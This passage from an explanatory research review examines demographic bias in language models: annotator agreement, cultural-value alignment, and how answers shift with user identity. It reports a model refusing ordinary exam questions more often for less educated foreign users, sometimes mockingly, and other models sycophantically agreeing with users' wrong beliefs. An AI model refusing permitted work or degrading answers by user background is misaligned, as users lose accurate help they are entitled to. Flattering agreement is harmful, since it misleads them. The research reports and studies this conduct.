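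These correlations may exaggerate the gap, because Black annotators made up only 4% to 13% of the total in four of the datasets. An average over fewer people is noisier, which lowers its correlation with the model's ratings. Suppose any two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.4, and each annotator's ratings correlate at 0.5 with the model's. The model's ratings will then correlate at 0.67 with the average of four annotators from one group but at 0.50 with a single annotator from another, even if the two groups have identical views.

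Logistic regressions on individual labels avoid this problem. Alipour and colleagues used them to predict whether a model gave exactly the same label as an annotator, which happened about 60% of the time. The comparison groups are men and White annotators, and both regressions also allow for differences between datasets:

| Predictor | Demographics only | With other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.021 | −0.036 |
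| Asian | −0.175 | −0.127 |
| Black | −0.071 | −0.118 |
| Hispanic | 0.049 | −0.045 (not significant) |
| Difficulty of the text | – | −1.747 |
| Annotator's sensitivity | – | 0.499 |
| Agreement with own ethnic group | – | 0.251 |
| Agreement with own gender | – | 0.208 |
| Offensiveness label | – | 1.788 |
| Pseudo-R² | 0.015 | 0.213 |

Difficulty measures how evenly the annotators' labels spread over the scale, and sensitivity measures how offensive an annotator finds a text compared with others who rated it. Adding these factors raises pseudo-R², a rough counterpart of R² for yes-or-no outcomes, from 0.015 to 0.213, so they predict agreement far better than race and gender do.

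However, the gap between White and Black annotators didn't disappear. If a model matches 60% of White annotators' labels, the coefficients imply that it matches about 58% of Black annotators' labels in the first regression and 57% in the second. The coefficient may have grown partly because adding strong predictors to a logistic regression tends to enlarge the other coefficients, even when the new predictors are unrelated to the existing ones. But there is no sign that difficulty explains the gap.

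Difficulty was bound to strongly predict a model's agreement with annotators. If annotators split evenly between two labels, the model can match only half of them whichever label it picks, but if 90% choose the same label, it can match 90%. This limit affects everyone who rates a given text, so it creates a false difference between groups only if some groups rate harder texts than others. Difficulty can therefore explain most of the variation in agreement but little of the gap between groups.

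Alipour and colleagues call all these factors confounders, but sensitivity may be a mediator. If Black annotators rate more comments as offensive because they have experienced more racism, their sensitivity is part of a real difference in judgment, and adjusting for it removes some of what the study set out to measure. Adjusting for the offensiveness label raises the same problem, because the label is the annotator's own judgment.

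Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reported more reassuring results in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, using three versions of each prompt. The entropy of people's labels was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator. Leaving entropy out of the analysis hardly changed the results for gender, race and education, so including it had not masked an effect of these characteristics. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets.

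Brown and colleagues expressed the group differences as probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.50 means no difference, and concluded that under-representing particular groups "is not a substantial concern". On what appears to be the same scale, Alipour and colleagues' coefficient of −0.118 for Black annotators is 0.47, which is also in that range. The two studies found differences of similar size, and disagree mostly about whether those differences are consistent and large enough to matter.

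The studies also grouped people differently. Brown and colleagues put all non-white annotators together, which can hide a gap that affects only some of them. In the toxicity dataset where their result reversed, Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini matched Asian annotators almost as well as White ones (0.65 against 0.66) but Black annotators much less well (0.41). Asian annotators outnumbered Black ones almost three to one. Alipour and colleagues also list 62% of this dataset's annotators as White, while the numbers in Brown and colleagues' paper come to 28%. Unless someone explains this discrepancy, the reversal is weak evidence that the direction of the gap varies.

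Telling a model whose judgment to predict often doesn't help, though it might be expected to if models simply had one group's point of view. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of annotators' recorded characteristics in prompts for five open models, and generally measured success by agreement beyond chance. Including one to three well-chosen characteristics sometimes improved agreement, but listing them all usually reduced it. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no such information.

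### Differences of opinion that remain

Without a correct answer, it is also less clear what a researcher should adjust for. On an exam, two groups can share the same misconceptions and differ only in how often they are right. In a poll, a group's opinion includes how divided it is. A group that splits evenly over a law differs from one that supports it almost unanimously, and a model that reproduces the split has matched something real about the group. Brown and colleagues make a similar point about their measure of difficulty, since annotators may disagree because a text is hard to judge or because they hold different views.

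Comparing the model with an artificial respondent that has no opinions can reveal a false resemblance. If the artificial respondent ranks the groups in the same order, the model's ranking is weak evidence of its views. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a version of this comparison for 20 countries. They asked ten models to answer a survey of cultural values as an average person from each country, and found that the answers stayed close to the global average. India seemed to be the best match, but only because Indian answers are also close to that average.

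They therefore divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from that country. A model that always gave the global average would score 1 for every country. The United States scored 1.99, so the models were about twice as close to it as the global average was. Germany was next with 1.13. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, which means the global average was closer to them than the models were. The models still resembled Americans after this correction, but India's score fell to 1.02.

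No one appears to have published a direct defence of alignment scores against Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' criticism. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) provide the best recent evidence that these scores can reflect real differences, in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. They asked each question 20 times and used the most common written answer instead of answer probabilities. They scored similarity from 0 to 1, based on how far apart the model's and the person's answers were on the response scale.

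The models were closer to people who were richer, better educated and less religious. The gap between people who found it easiest and hardest to live on their household income was 0.0385, or about a fifth of a step on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.051 between Protestants and Muslims, and 0.090 between Swedes and Bulgarians. Some questions concerned gender equality and gay rights. On these, most models either supported equal rights or refused to answer, so people with conservative views would be further from the models. That distance comes from a difference in opinion and doesn't depend on how divided each group is.

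Wightman and colleagues also calculated how close each group would be to an artificial respondent that always chose the middle of the scale. Groups differed in how often they gave extreme answers, but not in a way that could explain the main pattern. These differences may still matter for some groups and for models that favour the middle, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large. These two models had the highest average similarity to people overall (0.745 and 0.708), perhaps partly because a middle answer is never more than half the scale away from any other answer.

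The midpoint test deals with cautious answers but not with the effects of layout. Wightman and colleagues asked every question in English, with one wording and one scale direction, so shifts like those Khan and colleagues found could still explain part of the pattern.

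## Does a model answer differently when it is told who is asking?

Some models answer differently when told who is asking, but how much depends on the model and on how the user's identity is conveyed. Models released in early 2024 show the largest drops in accuracy. Tests of newer models mostly find small differences between groups, though no one appears to have repeated the main experiment on these models.

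This kind of experiment avoids the accuracy problem because it doesn't compare the model with people. Researchers ask the same questions several times, change only what the prompt reveals about the user, and score every answer with the same key. If $P_m(c_q|q,u)$ is the probability that a model gives the correct answer to question $q$ when user $u$ asks it, the gap between two users is

$$G(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_q\left[P_m(c_q|q,u)-P_m(c_q|q,v)\right]$$

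This formula doesn't use any group's exam results, so it doesn't matter whether rich students score higher than poor ones. A gap means that the model serves some users worse than others. But the formula can't show which group the model resembles when the prompt doesn't mention a user.

### Short biographies before exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. They asked each question with a short biography of the user before it and, as a control, without one.

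GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies. The instructions asked for someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", and for some users added that the person spoke poor English. The cleanest comparison uses pairs of biographies that differ in education but share the same hobbies and nearly the same wording. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| User | GPT-4, science | Claude, science | Llama, science | GPT-4, misconceptions | Claude, misconceptions | Llama, misconceptions |
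|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 44.1 |
| Educated American | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| Less educated American | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 45.7 |
| Educated Iranian | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 48.4 |
| Less educated Iranian | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 | 80.2 | 66.2 | 50.1 |

Claude's science score fell 26 points when the biography described the user as a less educated Iranian, but only four when it described a less educated American. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama's science score fell at least 11 points with every biography, and was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. Llama scored higher on misconceptions with a biography than without one. Its results in this table therefore look more like a general sensitivity to extra text than worse service for less educated people.

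Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested biographies of real doctoral students from the United States, Iran and China, taken from university websites and anonymised. With these, Llama scored 89% to 91% in science, about the same as without a biography. The researchers report no systematic difference between human-written and generated biographies, but Llama's science score for an educated American differed by more than 20 points between the two kinds.

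GPT-4 wrote the biographies of the doctoral students' less educated counterparts. With those biographies, Llama's science score fell to about 75% and GPT-4's to about 94%, but the drop could come from the style of the text as well as from the user's education. GPT-4 lost two to three points in science with all six of those biographies and less than one point with the two less educated users in the table. Each kind of user usually had only one biography, so it's hard to separate the effect of a trait from the effect of the particular text.

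Claude's results are harder to explain this way. With the six less educated biographies, it scored about 92% in science for American users, 80% for Iranian users and 84% for Chinese users. Being foreign did not by itself lower the scores, since Claude did as well for Chinese doctoral students as it did with no biography, and up to four points better on misconceptions. For Iranian doctoral students, it scored three to four points lower in science.

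TruthfulQA labels 437 of its questions adversarial, meaning that they target weaknesses in a model's truthfulness. GPT-4 and Llama did significantly worse for less educated users on these questions but not on the rest. Claude's results were similar on both types of question.

#### Refusals

Claude refused to answer 10.9% of the questions for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models refused no more often for these users than they did without a biography. A refusal doesn't count as correct, so if Claude would have got most of the refused questions right, refusals could explain more than half of its average drop in accuracy of about 11 points for these users.

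Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read Claude's refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated users. Some refusals imitated broken English. The refusals to less educated users from Iran or Russia covered topics such as nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and the September 11 attacks. In an example from Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking*, Claude declined to answer a less educated Russian user's question about nuclear bombs, but answered it correctly for a highly educated user.

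In cases like this, the model was able to answer correctly but didn't. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may encourage this, because it may reward a model for avoiding answers that could mislead a user. They also suggest that raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

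### Tests of newer models

The closest test on a 2026 model varied the user's writing style instead of telling the model who the user was. *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to reword medical exam questions in the style of people with low literacy, ordinary adults and college graduates, while keeping every clinical fact. GPT-5.4-mini then answered 82.4% of the questions correctly in the low-literacy style, 82.7% in the ordinary-adult style and 82.9% in the college-graduate style.

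The gap of 0.5 points between the low-literacy and educated styles could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 points in favour of the educated style to 1.0 point against it. The only significant gap, 1.0 point, was between the low-literacy style and the original question with added instructions to reason systematically. Those instructions represent skill with AI tools, not a social group. One significant result out of ten comparisons is also weak evidence. Real people with low literacy may also leave out facts that GPT-5.5 preserved.

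Other studies add a profile that has nothing to do with the question. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), this lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on tests of school mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. OpenAI's models were fairly robust, while Google's Gemini models were more likely to work irrelevant personal details into their answers. This is unequal treatment only if some people's profiles lower accuracy more than others'.

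*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares ten demographic personas by adding them to questions about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. Switching from one persona to another changed the accuracy of frontier models by at most 0.8 points. For some models, adding any persona made a larger difference. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 points, while another model lost five or six points with every persona.

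A user's opinions seem to affect answers more than a user's background does. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on philosophy questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Accuracy fell by an average of 14 percentage points when users stated an opinion about the answer, and by 15 when the prompt also included a personal profile. The profile did not significantly change how often eight of the nine models agreed with a user's wrong belief.

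However, a profile can affect answers if it is relevant to the question. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), models wrongly agreed with users on about 17% of factual questions, and adding the user's own profile raised this by about five points. Across all question types, another person's profile raised wrongful agreement by only 0.35 points, which could be chance. The user's own profile may hint at what they want to hear. If so, groups with different beliefs could receive different wrong answers even if the models don't respond to the group itself.

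### Writing style, conversations and names

Most users don't give a chatbot their biography, but their earlier messages may reveal something about them. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The questions included whether a symptom needed a doctor, whether the user qualified for a government benefit, and what salary to request. They tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

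In some areas, the models gave significantly different answers to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. They recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, and gave older people more politically conservative answers to factual questions.

These percentages show how many differences Kearney and colleagues could detect with thousands of conversations, not how large the differences were. For the medical and legal topics, they chose the questions on which each model was least certain, where small influences have the most effect. They measured whether answers were consistent across users, not whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show which users got worse information.

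Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, largely repeated the experiment with three models, including Qwen3.6 27B, and measured how large the differences were. Where groups differed significantly, the salaries recommended to the two most distinct groups were $360 apart on average and $571 at most. On yes-or-no questions, the models gave different answers to at most about 2.5 out of 50. Individual conversations could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

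The salaries that Google's Gemma 3 recommended varied more with the topic of the earlier conversation than with the user's background. Its recommendations differed by $1,494 on average between two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic. If they came from different groups, the difference was $1,508. If they came from the same group but had discussed different topics, it was $1,678.

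Topic may be a mediator, like accuracy in the Brazilian data. Younger users discussed job searches more often, and those conversations led to lower recommended salaries. This helps explain why younger users got slightly lower recommendations, and it can happen even if the model doesn't infer anyone's age. Whether to adjust for topic again depends on whether the aim is to find the cause of the difference or to measure what users receive.

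#### When different cues disagree

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller models on health, salary and legal advice. The user's race was signalled by a first name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave significant results in opposite directions. In 32% of cases, a study that used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about which racial group the model favoured.

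Part of the reason may be that models often don't infer the user's group from the cue. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of Black users from an explicit statement, but only 9% to 36% from names, depending on the list of names, and under 2% from earlier conversations. If names have no effect on a model's answers, the model may treat everyone equally, or it may not have linked the name to a group.

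A control prompt with no cue about the user's race isn't always neutral. GPT-5.2 usually gave the race of users without a cue as "Unknown", but the two smaller models identified nearly all of them as White. For models like these two, the control may partly measure how they answer White users.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues to a user's identity on seven models, none newer than 2025. They looked for differences by age, gender or ethnicity on eight tasks, giving 24 combinations of trait and task. They found significant differences in 20 combinations when users stated their identity in their own message, but in only one when the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, gave just the user's name.

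One of the tasks, judging whether 500 medical claims were true, has correct answers. For some cues, the models were more than five points less accurate for non-binary users than for men. But they showed significant group differences less often on this task than on questions about whether to see a doctor.

For people who write in a second language, the effect may appear more in longer responses than in multiple-choice scores. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models writing requests in more and less fluent English. The models mirrored weaker vocabulary and organisation but not spelling mistakes, and the quality of their responses differed substantially between the least and most fluent requests.

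### Giving names to simulated students

A researcher can also ask the model to imitate a student and assign the identity to that student. Any difference would then reflect the model's assumptions about how such students perform, not how well it would answer them as users. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play American students at four levels of ability on 631 mathematics questions. They used 48 first names, spread evenly across two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White).

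They then checked how closely the simulated class's success rate on each question tracked that of real students. These are the correlations for a class of 50 played by Gemma 2 9B:

| How the prompt identified students | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Random student number | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One name for the whole class | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
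| Different names across gender and race | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Varied names gave the best results, but random numbers, which carry no information about gender or race, produced between a third and about 70% of the gain. Some of the benefit may come from varying the prompt, which makes the simulated students' answers less alike. Acquaye and colleagues say they can't tell whether the rest comes from stereotypes, more specific prompts or something else.

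When a whole class shared one name, the average correlation was 0.64 for Hispanic names, 0.63 for White and Black names, and 0.60 for Asian names. The correlations varied more between individual names, with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09, so the differences between racial groups may be due to chance.

These correlations are with the success rates of all students, so they can't show whether a simulated Black student answers like a real one. Acquaye and colleagues did compare results by gender and found correlations of 0.69 to 0.74. But boys and girls probably find mostly the same questions hard, so a simulation could reach these figures without capturing any difference between them.

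The models also reproduced students' mistakes poorly. The most common wrong answer in the simulated class matched that of real students on 31% to 47% of questions. On a question with four options, a random pick among the three wrong ones would match about 33% of the time, not the 25% that Acquaye and colleagues give as chance, so the weakest models may have done no better than chance.

### Why easy questions can hide a gap

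A model that gets nearly everything right can still lose many points, as Claude did in science. But if the user's identity influences the answers only slightly, scores on an easy test will change little, because the model will still usually choose the correct option. Its score also has almost no room to rise for a favoured group.

The size of this effect is easy to work out if every question is equally hard for the model. Suppose a biography multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $r$. Accuracy then changes from $p$ to

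$$p'=\frac{rp}{1-p+rp}$$

With $r=0.6$, the results are:

| Accuracy without the biography | Accuracy with it | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 12.5 |
| 80% | 70.6% | 9.4 |
| 96% | 93.5% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 98.3% | 0.7 |

GPT-4's science score fell from 96.2% to about 94% with the six less educated biographies, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.6. Its rate of wrong or missing answers rose by more than half, even though the drop in score looks small, and a similar influence on a harder test could have lowered its score by around ten points. On real tests the drop would probably be smaller than in the table, because a model is nearly certain about some questions even when its average score is low.

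A repeat of the AAAI study on current models would therefore need questions that those models often get wrong. SciQ would be a poor choice, since even GPT-4 got 96% on it. Researchers could pick questions that a model answers correctly 50% to 80% of the time when no user is mentioned, as long as they measure the gap on fresh runs. They should also report results on ordinary questions, because a gap on the hardest ones would exaggerate what most users experience.

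The ceiling can't explain all the small gaps in newer models, however. GPT-5.4-mini scored about 83% on the medical questions, low enough for a difference to show. By the same formula, an $r$ of 0.6 would have put the low-literacy style more than eight points behind the educated one, but Jin and colleagues' confidence interval rules out a gap of more than about two points. GPT-5.4-mini could still respond to a biography that states the user's education, because that may be a stronger cue than a change of writing style.
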